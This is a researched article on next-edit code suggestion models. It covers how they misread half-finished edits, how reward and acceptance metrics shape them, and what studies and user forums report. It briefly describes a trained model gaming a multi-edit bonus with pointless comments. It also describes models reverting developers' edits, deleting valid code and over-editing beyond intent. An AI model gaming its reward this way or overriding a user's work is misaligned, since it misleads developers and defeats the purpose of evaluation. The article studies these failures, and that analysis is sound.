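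Reinforcement learning can make a model less restrained. Chen and colleagues found that it raised their location model's accuracy on real moves from 72.6% to 75.6% but lowered its accuracy at staying put from 89.4% to 81.6%. They attribute this shift to how often moves occur in real work, and they accepted the loss because they cared more about finding necessary moves than about avoiding unnecessary ones.

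Their scoring rule may have contributed. A correct location earned 1 and anything else earned −1. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to a jump to the first use of `timeout`, a 35% chance to staying put, and the rest to other places. Jumping has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and staying has 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3. Jumping therefore scores higher on average, even though it will be wrong 60% of the time. Duvvur and colleagues argue that an unnecessary jump does more harm than this rule reflects, because it breaks the developer's concentration and weakens trust in the next suggestion. To account for that harm, the rule would have to penalize a wrong jump more than a missed one.

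The balance of examples needs to be rechecked whenever the training data changes. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports that when the team merged Copilot's separate models into one, some versions again moved away from the cursor too readily, and the team had to rebalance its examples once more.

### Supplying bad edits as well as good ones

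According to GitHub, supervised training, which uses recorded or teacher-written answers, shows the model good edits but never what makes an edit bad. This is because the training penalty for each example depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. Suppose the answer is a rename to `deadline` and the model gives it 10%. The penalty is the same whether the other 90% goes to sensible names such as `limit` or to deleting the parameter. But a developer can fix a wrong name in a second, while the deletion defeats the purpose of the change.

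Reinforcement learning can treat them differently because it scores the model's own attempts. GitHub uses the grader mentioned earlier for this. The team kept examining the model's output for new kinds of unhelpful edit and updated the grader's criteria to match. The grader also checks whether the developer can easily read the change on the screen. On code where the developer's next edit is unknown, though, the grader has to resolve the same ambiguity as the model.

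A newer design gives the grader more information. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes how they trained the merged model. When a recorded edit exists, the grader receives it as an example of a good answer, which here shows that the developer went on to type `deadline`. When the recorded answer is to do nothing, any edit scores zero. If the model stays silent where the recording contains an edit, a separate grader decides whether silence was reasonable. The pass mark is 0.5 for silence and 0.8 for an edit. The teams found that models trained with leniency towards silence in ambiguous cases did better with real users.

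No-edit examples make up 45% of the 17,454 examples in the supervised stage, over twice the share Chen and colleagues chose. They make up 20.9% of the 65,914 examples in the first phase of reinforcement learning, which relies more on graders. Of these, 2,347 belong to a category for insufficient or ambiguous intent, which would include the deleted `timeout`.

In a simplified example, the model produces eight answers for each situation, and a grader scores each answer 1 or 0. Suppose four answers suggest nothing, three delete the uses of `timeout`, and one picks the name `limit`. If the grader passes only the four that suggest nothing, the average score is 0.5. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model becomes more likely to suggest nothing and less likely to delete the uses of `timeout`.

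If all eight answers delete the uses, they all score 0, so none is better than the average and there is nothing to reinforce. The teams discard situations in which the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Training with the grader can therefore correct a misreading that the model makes some of the time, but one that it makes every time has to be corrected another way, such as with new supervised examples.

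Training with a badly chosen score can also introduce new faults. The Microsoft teams tried a bonus for answers that contained several edits, because the editor can show the later ones without another request. The models began adding pointless edits that earned the bonus, such as trivial comments. Versions trained without the bonus generally did better on the teams' quality measures, although the comparison wasn't controlled, and the teams dropped the bonus.

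Scores based on similar text have a less obvious weakness. For their edit-writing model, Chen and colleagues gave 1 for an exact match, half the similarity score if the answer was more than 50% similar to the recorded edit, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the recorded edit is the finished rename of `fetch`, and that similarity means one minus the share of characters that would have to change across all four lines:

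| Suggestion | Characters that differ, of 122 | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename to `deadline` | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rename to `limit` | 28 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Delete the parameter | 36 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The deletion scores almost as high as a rename to a different name, and far above the −1 meant for irrelevant answers. Most of the function is the same in every version, so the difference in purpose has little effect on the score. A grader that judged the code by its meaning could in principle do much better.

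### What GitHub's release figures measure

GitHub released three major updates to its next edit model in 2025. It compared each with the model then in use, measuring how often the editor showed suggestions, how often developers accepted them and how often they hid them:

| Change in | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of showing suggestions | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Rate of acceptance | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
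| Rate of hiding | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

After complaints about too many suggestions, GitHub made the model in its May release suggest edits less often. GitHub says its methods for doing this have included adding no-edit examples and setting stricter thresholds. The November release came after nearly thirty candidates had failed to beat the May model.

If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accepted, we can multiply the first two rows to estimate how the number of accepted suggestions changed. It rose by about 30% in April (1.179 × 1.100 ≈ 1.30), barely changed in May (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00), and fell by about 4% in November (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96). If so, the large gains in acceptance rate in May and November came from showing fewer suggestions that developers would have rejected or ignored. That is an improvement for developers who found the model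 distracting, but it doesn't show that the model got better at working out what developers were trying to do.

The rates don't record what the developer intended. If a developer accepts the deletion of `timeout` and undoes it a moment later, the acceptance still counts. If the model learns to suggest nothing after a bare deletion, the number of suggestions falls by the same amount whether the missing suggestion would have been a misreading or the correct rename. A developer may hide a suggestion because it is wrong, came too soon or covers the code they want to read. The rates are also averages over every kind of edit, so a model could get worse at half-finished renames while all three rates improved.

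Developers also disagree on how much help they want. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, describe a single Copilot model trained to work at low, medium or high eagerness. To build its first training set, they collected answers from several versions of the model, filtered them for quality and sorted them by the number of characters each would change. The eagerness settings let developers control how much the model offers, but an edit's size is a poor guide to whether it fits their intent. In the half-finished `fetch`, deleting the parameter changes 25 characters and renaming it to `deadline` changes 32, so by this measure the deletion is the more conservative edit.

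## How often do models misread or undo a developer's edits?

Reversals are easier to count than other misreadings because a researcher can identify them by comparing the assistant's suggestion with the developer's last edit. Recognising the deletion of `timeout` as a misreading also requires knowing that the developer was planning a rename, and recordings of editing rarely include plans. Published studies therefore measure reversals fairly directly, but usually judge intent by the code that the developer ended up with.

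Some of the most direct figures come from *Diff Diffusion*, a ByteDance paper by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They measured how often each next edit model undid a small change the user had just made and, in other cases, how often it deleted valid code that it should have kept.

| Model | Undid the latest change | Deleted valid code | Right edit when one was due | Silent when none was due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
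| ByteDance's earlier model | 9.0% | 1.0% | 45.9% | 91.7% |
| ByteDance's new model, final version | 10.0% | 0.5% | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Mercury-Coder | 52.5% | 19.5% | 32.0% | 54.3% |

Mercury-Coder, from Inception Labs, and ByteDance's new model are both diffusion models, which revise many parts of a text at once instead of writing it from left to right. That design alone can't explain the gap between them. ByteDance had an advantage in the comparison because it wrote the test and trained its own models for this kind of input.

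The new model made the right edit more often than the old one and was better at withholding suggestions when none was needed, but it was no better at preserving recent edits. Every rate in the first two columns is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 cases. If so, the difference between 9% and 10% is two cases.

Neither count would reliably include the deletion of `timeout`. The deletion doesn't undo the developer's change, and whether it removes valid code depends on what the developer is planning.

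### What developers do with code they have accepted

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) used later versions of the code as evidence of what developers wanted. Their dataset, DECODE, holds 53,614 before-and-after pairs, mostly in Python, from 1,141 developers. The pairs belong to 5,831 sequences, each beginning with AI-written code that a developer accepted.

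The recordings come from a VS Code extension that offered completions from 20 models and saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. The researchers traced each accepted completion through later versions of the file by comparing them line by line, and discarded snippets that no longer resembled the completion. One researcher also marked the edits in 125 pairs by hand, and the automatic procedure had detected 94.7% of those edits.

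DECODE also excludes any version saved within ten seconds of the previous one. Suppose a developer renames a variable by deleting `timeout`, pausing for two seconds and typing `deadline`. The extension saves a version with the name missing, but that version stays in the dataset only if the one before it is at least ten seconds older. DECODE therefore probably contains fewer half-finished edits than real work does, though many more than commits do.

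Developers gave up on 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Many of the rest kept it almost unchanged, and in 36% of cases the developer's added code made up less than 5% of the final version. Across all the saved edits, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted details such as names and values, and 9% removed it.

None of these figures measures how often models misread edits. A developer may drop a completion because it has a bug, it never suited the task, or the plan has changed. The completions also came from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers may keep more of what current models write. But the figures do show that developers often intend to remove code, so an assistant that treats every deletion as the first half of a rename will misread some deletions.

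Developers also change their minds while editing. When their first edit to a completion adapted a name or a value, their next edit removed the whole completion in 23% of cases. The final code therefore doesn't always show what they wanted when they made the first edit.

### Predicting the finished code from one edit

Liang and colleagues then tested whether models could infer what a developer was trying to write. Each model received the original completion, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit, and had to write the finished version. For the real recordings, the finished version was the last one within ten minutes.

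The researchers left out sequences that ended with no code, because they considered it harder to train a model to write nothing. This reduced the set from 5,831 sequences to 4,710. The prompt still allowed a model to answer that the completion would disappear, but that answer was always wrong on the remaining examples. The test can therefore show when a model wrongly predicts a deletion, but not when it misses a real one. The prompt also included a warning that a completion missing from an intermediate version might come back, which would help with a half-finished rename.

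The recordings didn't include tests to run the code, so the researchers scored the answers by their similarity to the developer's final version. They caution that a higher score means closer agreement with what the developer wrote, not firm evidence that a model understood the intent. In the earlier calculation, deleting `timeout` from `fetch` had a similarity of 0.70 to the finished rename.

To test more directly whether models follow a developer's intent, the researchers also wrote 15 small Python problems with known correct continuations, adapted from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Five problems involved changing behaviour, five improving quality and five adapting details. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave each answer 0 for undoing the developer's edit, 1 for keeping the edit but adding nothing, 2 for a partly correct continuation and 3 for a fully correct one.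 The researchers report average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 25 answers, the judge agreed well with a human rater.

This scale ranks doing nothing above undoing the developer's work, which seems right for an editor. But it has no obvious place for the `timeout` deletion, which keeps the developer's edit and then continues in the wrong direction.

The test included five large models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest at 0.71, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.69. In 71% of errors across the large models, the model undid the developer's edit and restored the original completion.

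The 71% is a share of errors, not of all answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 12 errors between them, and in 8 of these the model undid an edit that had left the code unfinished. If each model answered each problem once, they undid the edit in 8 of 30 answers, or about 27%. With so few answers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, but it is still likely to be higher than the 7% to 10% that ByteDance found for the various versions of its new model. The higher rate fits Zed's experience with its teacher model, since that model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all general models without special training to leave fresh edits alone.

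In one of the problems, a function uses two nested loops to find out whether any two numbers in a list are close together. An `if` statement skips the case where both loops are at the same position in the list. The developer has typed `#` above that statement to begin a comment explaining it. DeepSeek-V3.2 removed the `#` and made the inner loop start one position after the outer loop's, so that the `if` statement was no longer needed. The new code gives the same answers with fewer comparisons and is arguably an improvement, but the developer only wanted to write a comment.

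This is also *over-editing*, which means changing more than the developer's intent requires. To measure it, Liang and colleagues marked the lines in each problem that should stay the same. The large models changed an average of 3.5 of these lines, despite a prompt to make only the minimal necessary edits. Like the 71%, this figure covers the large models as a group, so it doesn't show which over-edits most.

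The prompt may have caused some of the reversals. It instructed models to preserve the code's behaviour, but more than half of the edits in DECODE change it. Following that instruction literally could lead a model to favour the original completion whenever the developer had begun to change the code's behaviour.

### What training on real edits changed

The researchers also fine-tuned six small open models, training them further on DECODE's edits. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, about the size that code editors use for next edit suggestions. After fine-tuning, they changed 1.5 lines unnecessarily, less than half as many as the large models. But their answers were worse overall, and the best two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, scored 0.53 and 0.51.

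The models made 20 errors when the developer's edit left the code unfinished. In 10 they wrote a wrong implementation, in 6 they undid the edit, and in 4 they failed to continue it. They made another 8 errors on code that already looked complete, and in 6 of those they changed the code into something incorrect.

The scores suggest that these 28 errors belong to the two best small models. If so, those models undid the developer's edit in 6 of 30 answers, compared with 8 of 30 for the two best large models. Reversals are a smaller share of the small models' errors (6 of 28, compared with 8 of 12) mainly because those models made so many other errors, so the smaller share doesn't show that training on real edits prevents most reversals.

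Fine-tuning also seems to have made the models too likely to leave code unchanged. In 26% of their errors, they left the code exactly as it was after the developer's first edit, which Liang and colleagues interpret as placing too much trust in the edit. For someone typing in an editor, a missing suggestion is less of a problem than a reversed edit, so some of this may be a worthwhile tradeoff.

Training helped least with the most common kind of edit, which changed what the code did. On the 15 problems, similarity to the expected answer rose by only 0.07 for these edits, compared with about 0.3 for edits that adapted details or improved quality. The researchers suggest that changing what code does requires understanding what it means, which is harder to learn than syntax.

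The results also show that a model's answers can be closer to the expected text without being more correct. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers to the 15 problems were more similar to the expected text than Qwen3-8B's (0.77 against 0.72), but Qwen3-8B scored higher when the judge assessed whether the answers continued the developer's edit correctly.

### Replaying commits one edit at a time

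DECODE follows single snippets, while *EditFlow* covers changes across several files, where an assistant also has to choose which edit comes next. *EditFlow* represents each commit as a graph of edits, with an arrow from one edit to another if a developer who had just finished the first would naturally think of the second.

Two edits can have an arrow between them in one direction, in both directions, or not at all. Cutting a block of code leads naturally to pasting it elsewhere, so the arrow runs one way. Deleting a parameter from a function's definition and deleting the matching arguments from its calls can happen in either order, so the arrows run both ways. The arrows describe a developer's train of thought, not what the program needs to run. Arrows from edit A to B and from B to C don't imply an arrow from A to C, because a suggestion to go straight from A to C leaves a gap that the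 developer has to work out.

One commit to kitty, a terminal program, adds a parameter named `for_keep_focus` through eight edits in four files. Eight edits can be made in 40,320 orders, but few make sense to a person. After the developer adds the parameter to a function call, only two of the seven remaining edits follow naturally, the changes to the first line and the body of the function being called. When the researchers tried this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it skipped both and went to a function further along. They then made both edits themselves and asked Cursor for the next one. Cursor suggested a correct edit, but also proposed reverting the change to the function's body.

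Unlike the half-typed text in Zed's reversals, this was a finished edit, and the rest of the commit relied on it.

To measure how common such suggestions are, the researchers replayed 50 Python commits, using graphs that they had drawn by hand. A program started from the old version of the code, made one edit and asked the assistant for more. If any suggestion was a natural next edit, the program applied one of those. Otherwise it applied a natural next edit from the commit itself, and it continued until the commit was complete. Every suggestion fell into one of four categories:

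| Category | Meaning | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | In the commit, and a natural next step | 28.23% | 34.16% |
| Jump | In the commit, but too early | 9.84% | 7.82% |
| Revert | Undoes an edit already made | 6.45% | 6.79% |
| Break | Not in the commit | 55.48% | 51.23% |

On average across the two tools, 68.81% of recommendations disrupted the developer's flow. This headline figure includes every category except Keep. Recommendations in the Jump category, which were correct but ill-timed, averaged 8.83%.

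The 68.81% doesn't measure how often models misread edits, and no developer was present to be disrupted. More than three quarters of it is Break, which includes any suggestion outside the commit, such as a useful comment the original programmer never wrote, an ordinary bug, or an edit to an unrelated file. Break also includes misreadings, such as a deletion in place of a rename, but the figures don't separate them. Jump covers edits the developer wanted to make later, so those aren't misreadings either.

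Revert is the category closest to the reversals in the other studies. Its share of 6% to 7% is not directly comparable to ByteDance's similar figures for its own models, which come from test cases built around a change the user had just made. The revert rate is a share of all suggestions, including many made while the assistant was processing another part of the project.

The test conditions also differed from those of a next edit suggestion. The researchers tested Cursor's command-line agent, not the Tab feature in its editor. Both tested tools could read the project and run commands, and both received the commit message, which describes the change in words. The replay also made the task easier because the simulated developer never accepted a wrong suggestion that could have misled the assistant later. The tools date from 2025, and current versions may do better.

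### Filtering out suggestions that don't follow

*EditFlow* also describes a filter that works with any assistant. The filter uses a language model to judge whether each suggestion follows naturally from the developer's latest edit. It shows the suggestions that do, ranked by the model's confidence, and holds the rest in case they fit later.

This model's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise them, using its successes and failures on pairs of edits that people had labelled. The model labelled 87.26% of new pairs correctly with the final version, compared with 53.27% with instructions the researchers wrote themselves.

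They tested the filter by replaying another 500 commits, this time also with CoEdPilot, a smaller research system. Precision here is the share of suggestions that belong to the commit and are still to be made, whether or not the timing is right:

| Tool | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | Revert without filter | Revert with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 33.0% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
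| Claude Code | 40.5% | 50.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| CoEdPilot | 14.8% | 35.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The reported average relative gain in precision is 66.99% across this test and a smaller one on 25 commits that people had labelled. Most of that average comes from CoEdPilot, whose precision more than doubled in both tests. Cursor and Claude Code gained between 21% and 29%, or about nine or ten percentage points. However, the tools then found slightly fewer of the edits in each commit.

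The filter removed reversals at about the same rate as Cursor's other suggestions, so the number of reversals fell but their share of the suggestions shown hardly changed.

It also added an average of 1.7 seconds to each request. That is little for an agent that already takes 45 seconds or more, but Zed allowed only 200 milliseconds in total for a typical next edit suggestion, so an editor would need a much faster version.

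One of the filter's mistakes is almost the same as the `timeout` case. In a commit from Zulip, a chat program, the developer was renaming a class from `StreamScheduledMessageAPI` to `APIScheduledStreamMessageDict`. The latest edit had removed the old name from the imports in one file. The right next edit was to rename the class in its definition. Cursor suggested deleting the definition instead, and the filter let the suggestion through.

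The filter worked as designed. It checks whether a suggestion is a plausible continuation, not whether it is the one the developer has in mind. Deleting a class follows naturally from deleting its import, and a developer who was removing the class would have wanted this suggestion. *EditFlow* attributes the mistake to the several plans that one edit can lead to. The paper calls this a recurring kind of failure but doesn't say how often it occurs.

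The filter can also hide a correct suggestion that follows from an earlier edit, because it compares suggestions only with the latest edit. This happened in a commit from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Comparing suggestions with more of the edit history would help there, though not necessarily with the Zulip class.

### Did people work faster with the filter?

The researchers then gave three editing tasks to 32 computer science students, in four groups of eight. Two groups used Claude Code and two used CoEdPilot, in each case with or without the filter. Everyone received a detailed description of the change, a first edit to start from and tests that showed when they had finished. The average times, in minutes, were:

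| Task | Claude Code | Claude Code with filter | CoEdPilot | CoEdPilot with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a new argument through a chain of calls | 7.51 | 6.88 | 9.87 | 7.00 |
| Make the kitty change | 12.41 | 8.00 | 13.09 | 6.57 |
| Replace a repeated condition with a function | 4.14 | 3.53 | 4.41 | 3.82 |

Averaged over the six comparisons, the filter reduced the time taken by about 25%. Most of the saving came from the kitty task, where the difference was clear for both tools. In the first task, only the CoEdPilot groups differed by more than chance would easily explain, and in the third, neither tool's groups did. The third task consists of 14 nearly identical replacements, so almost any order is natural and the filter has little to remove.

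The kitty task was hard partly because the code contains functions called `set_active_tab`, `_set_active_tab` and `set_active_tab_idx`, only one of which needed changing. One participant without the filter spent more than ten seconds checking suggestions at each of 13 places. Another spent about 60% of the task debugging. It is therefore plausible that the filter saved time by sparing people bad suggestions. But *EditFlow* also uses kitty as the example to introduce the problem, so the gain there may be larger than on a typical commit.

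The study measures how long it takes to finish a change whose purpose everyone knows, not whether the assistant identified that purpose. A filter could save time just by removing irrelevant suggestions.

*EditFlow* also cites an early-2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, and gives broken flow as a key reason. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, has since found signs of a speed-up. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error include no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably hides some of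 the benefit.

Newer models have brought further gains. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An assistant can evidently save its user time overall and still make many unwanted suggestions.

### What Cursor users describe

In *Tab Autocomplete*, an early 2026 thread on Cursor's user forum, a user described typing `def event_end` and accepting the suggested completion. Cursor's Tab feature then immediately marked the next two methods for deletion. Cursor replied that this was a known bug, in which Tab can become too aggressive after the developer accepts an edit, and mentioned similar reports from people working in Python, TypeScript and C#. The same user found Tab very good at deletions they wanted, such as finding the remaining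 debug messages after the first few were gone.

An earlier thread, *Tab complete suddenly very agressive*, contains similar complaints from October and November 2025. One user reported that Tab suggested deleting blocks of code they had just accepted and put back code they had deliberately deleted. Another estimated that Tab suggested deleting healthy code once every five to ten acceptances. That estimate is one person's impression during a bad week, and people who have no trouble with a feature rarely post about it, so the threads can't provide a rate.

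Many of these deletions don't look like misreadings. One suggestion would have removed half of a function's description and left the file invalid, which no developer would want. It is more plausible that a developer would want to delete a block they had just accepted, since 21% of first edits in DECODE removed the accepted code. A model trained on recordings like these could learn that accepted code is often deleted soon afterwards, but the thread doesn't establish that this caused the suggestions.

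Some suggestions combine a correct edit with a harmful one. In *What is going on with autocomplete?*, a user describes a suggestion that completed the name of a style for a web page but also removed attributes from an element further down the file, off screen. The page then stopped working properly without any error. In the 2025 thread, a user in the habit of pressing Tab reported sometimes not noticing when suggestions deleted good code, which led to errors.

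## Does accepting a suggestion show that it was what the developer wanted?

When a Cursor user presses Tab out of habit and deletes good code, the editor still records an accepted suggestion. Companies train their models on such records because developers produce them constantly, without extra effort. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Another reason is that the person accepting or rejecting a suggestion knows what the change was for.

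Pressing Tab is good evidence of intent if the developer has read the edit and understood what it would do. Otherwise it's much weaker.

### The reward behind Cursor Tab

In September 2025, Cursor released a version of Tab trained by reinforcement learning on developers' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one that the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average:

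```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so to maximise the reward, the model should show a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance and otherwise show nothing. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere to suggest more edits.

Jackson and colleagues chose to train Cursor's Tab model itself rather than filter its output, so that the decision to show a suggestion could draw on what the model had already learned about code. Copilot used a filter in 2022, a small separate model that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Training Tab this way requires responses to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases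 a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours each round.

The same reasoning works for other gains and losses. If a right suggestion gains *a* and a wrong one loses *b*, and *p* is now the chance that the suggestion is right, showing it is worthwhile when:

```
ap − b(1 − p) > 0,  which means  p > b / (a + b)
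```

Suppose a correct deletion saves the developer ten seconds and a wrong one wastes thirty. The threshold is then 30 / (10 + 30), or 75%. In the earlier example, the chance that the developer was removing `timeout` rose from 12% to about 63% when the cursor moved into the body of the function. An editor with a 25% threshold would offer the deletion at that point, but one with a 75% threshold would not offer it yet.

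A larger penalty in Cursor's reward would make the model suggest edits less often, but the penalty would still apply only to rejected suggestions. Rejecting a wrong deletion takes the developer little more than a glance. The developer loses the thirty seconds by accepting it, and the reward counts that acceptance as a success.

Suppose that everyone who is removing the parameter accepts the deletion, and that 20% of those who are renaming it accept by mistake. If the chance that a developer is removing it is 12%, the chance of acceptance is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.20, or about 30%. That is above Cursor's threshold, so training would favour showing the deletion, even though about 60% of the developers who accepted it wanted a rename.

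Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the developer's time. Let *V* be the time it takes to check a suggestion, *W* the time to write the code by hand, and *E* the time spent fixing the suggestion after accepting it. If the suggestion appears without delay, showing it saves time on average when:

```
p > V / (W − E)
```

Here *p* is again the chance of acceptance. With made-up times of 2 seconds to check, 12 to write and 4 to fix, the threshold is 2 / 8, or 25%, the same as Cursor's. If mistaken acceptances raise the average fixing time to 9 seconds, the threshold rises to 67%. If fixing takes 12 seconds or more on average, showing the suggestion never saves time, however likely the developer is to accept it.

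This formula includes the time lost by accepting a wrong edit, but the times it relies on are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues could explain only 13% of the variation in how long programmers spent checking suggestions, and they expected writing and fixing times to be even harder to predict. They ended up relying on the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), much as with GitHub's later releases. Developers benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to deal with. But the figures don't show how many accepted edits were mistakes, how many stayed in the code, or whether the model now withholds some edits that developers would have found useful.

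### Raising the rate without improving the edits

JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested a small filter that hides completions developers seem unlikely to accept, without changing the model that writes them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acceptance rate rose by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin. The share of code that developers wrote through completions fell by 10% to 14%, but each comparison had fewer than 300 users and the fall could be due to chance.

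Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about suggestions in the company's Windsurf editor, argues that an acceptance rate can be too high. A company could raise the rate by showing only the most obvious edits, perhaps once an hour. Cognition instead kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code developers accepted.

The interface also affects how often developers accept suggestions. Google's Smart Paste suggests corrections to code that a developer has just pasted. At first, a suggestion vanished as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled it out of view. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that keeping it visible for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%, slightly more than Cursor's gain from training. This was an improvement, since developers had probably been missing useful suggestions, but the edits themselves hadn't changed.

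Acceptance also depends on what the developer is doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about something else. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels and 62% without them.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In Mozannar and colleagues' data, a suggestion counted as rejected if the programmer kept typing. A developer who types `d` when the deletion of `timeout` appears may have judged the suggestion wrong or never looked at it. Other companies count only explicit dismissals, which can change separately from acceptances. When Zed replaced Zeta2 with Zeta2.1, explicit rejections fell by 4.10% while acceptances rose by only 0.51%.

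The acceptance rate is therefore a poor way to compare tools. Chen and colleagues call such comparisons misleading because a tool that offers unrequested edits one by one can be rejected many more times than one that works from a written request. Even when the interface is the same, the rate can fail to reflect a benefit. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with a larger CodeLlama model than with a smaller one, but they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. That difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but the rate did not rise to match the time saved.

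### Why developers accept edits they don't want

The deletion of `timeout` is easy to accept. The preview covers four lines, and the function looks tidier without the parameter. Accepting it takes one keypress, but checking for calls that still pass a time limit may mean opening other files.

Some developers admit to checking very little. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, surveyed people at a large technology company and a US university about next edit suggestions. After discarding responses that failed an attention check, they had 269, nearly two thirds of them from professional developers:

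| Reported behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Always review suggestions thoroughly | 28.6% |
| Only skim suggestions or rarely check them | 32.0% |
| Accept suggestions because the code looks "clean" | 55.0% |
| Accept unreviewed code to avoid typing something long or complex | 37.9% |
| Check the functional logic first | 57.2% |
| Explicitly check security | 12.3% |

The survey was mainly about security and relied on people's descriptions of their own habits. The 55% is still worrying for half-finished renames, because a wrong deletion often leaves clean code.

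Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested which suggestions people accept. They gave 55 students in a first-year Java course an hour to solve a standard exercise with an assistant that suggested one line at a time. The students didn't know that the assistant would occasionally and deliberately suggest a line that contradicted what they were doing, such as `count--`, which lowers a counter, when they needed `count++`, which raises it. Like the deletion of `timeout`, such a line can be valid code and still defeat the programmer's immediate purpose.

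Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted a larger share of the bad lines planted among them (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). This is partly expected, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the bad lines too, and the planted lines count towards both rates. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted fewer planted lines, but this correlation was weak (−0.26). The correlations don't show how often a typical student was fooled, and experienced developers may be fooled less often.

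Developers may also accept a wrong suggestion because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. That task wasn't programming, but developers face a similar choice between pressing Tab and stopping to trace where else the program uses `fetch`.

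Lyu and colleagues argue that a run of good suggestions makes people less careful with the next one. This is plausible, but their laboratory test doesn't establish it, because no developers took part. They report that an insecure edit after a series of good ones was "accepted" in 69% of cases. That figure measures how often Zed's Zeta model produced an insecure edit at the end of the series.

They also tested what happens outside the code on screen, using files that contained the same security flaw in several places. They simulated a developer who fixed the first flaw and then accepted every suggestion that followed. Zeta skipped some of the remaining flaws in 90% of cases, and four commercial editors did so in 52.5% on average. A developer who looks only at the places the editor jumps to would not see the flaws it skipped. An editor could also skip some uses of a parameter that are scattered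 across a long file.

Developers can accept a suggestion before checking whether it is what they wanted. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers often treated AI code as a draft and went back and forth between reviewing and changing it. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), one participant said Copilot "just knows" what he wanted to type, when the suggestion was incorrect. Another accepted a Copilot refactoring and called it correct, then ran into an error, realised the approach was wrong and wrote the function herself. The error gave her a reason to look again, which the wrong deletion in `fetch` may not do.

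Some researchers discard acceptances they don't trust. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses records from an editor extension that shows two completions at once. It keeps only the cases where the developer chose the second, because someone who chose the first may never have read the second.

### Checking what survives

Checking whether accepted code is still there later would be better than only counting acceptances. In Hutchison and colleagues' experiment, students used Tab to accept an average of 17.1 suggestions that they didn't immediately change and another 17.7 that they did. Counting Tab presses would classify both groups as successes.

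GitHub moved towards such a measure for another reason. The original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks accepted and retained characters, the suggested text that stays in the developer's code. A newer completion model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

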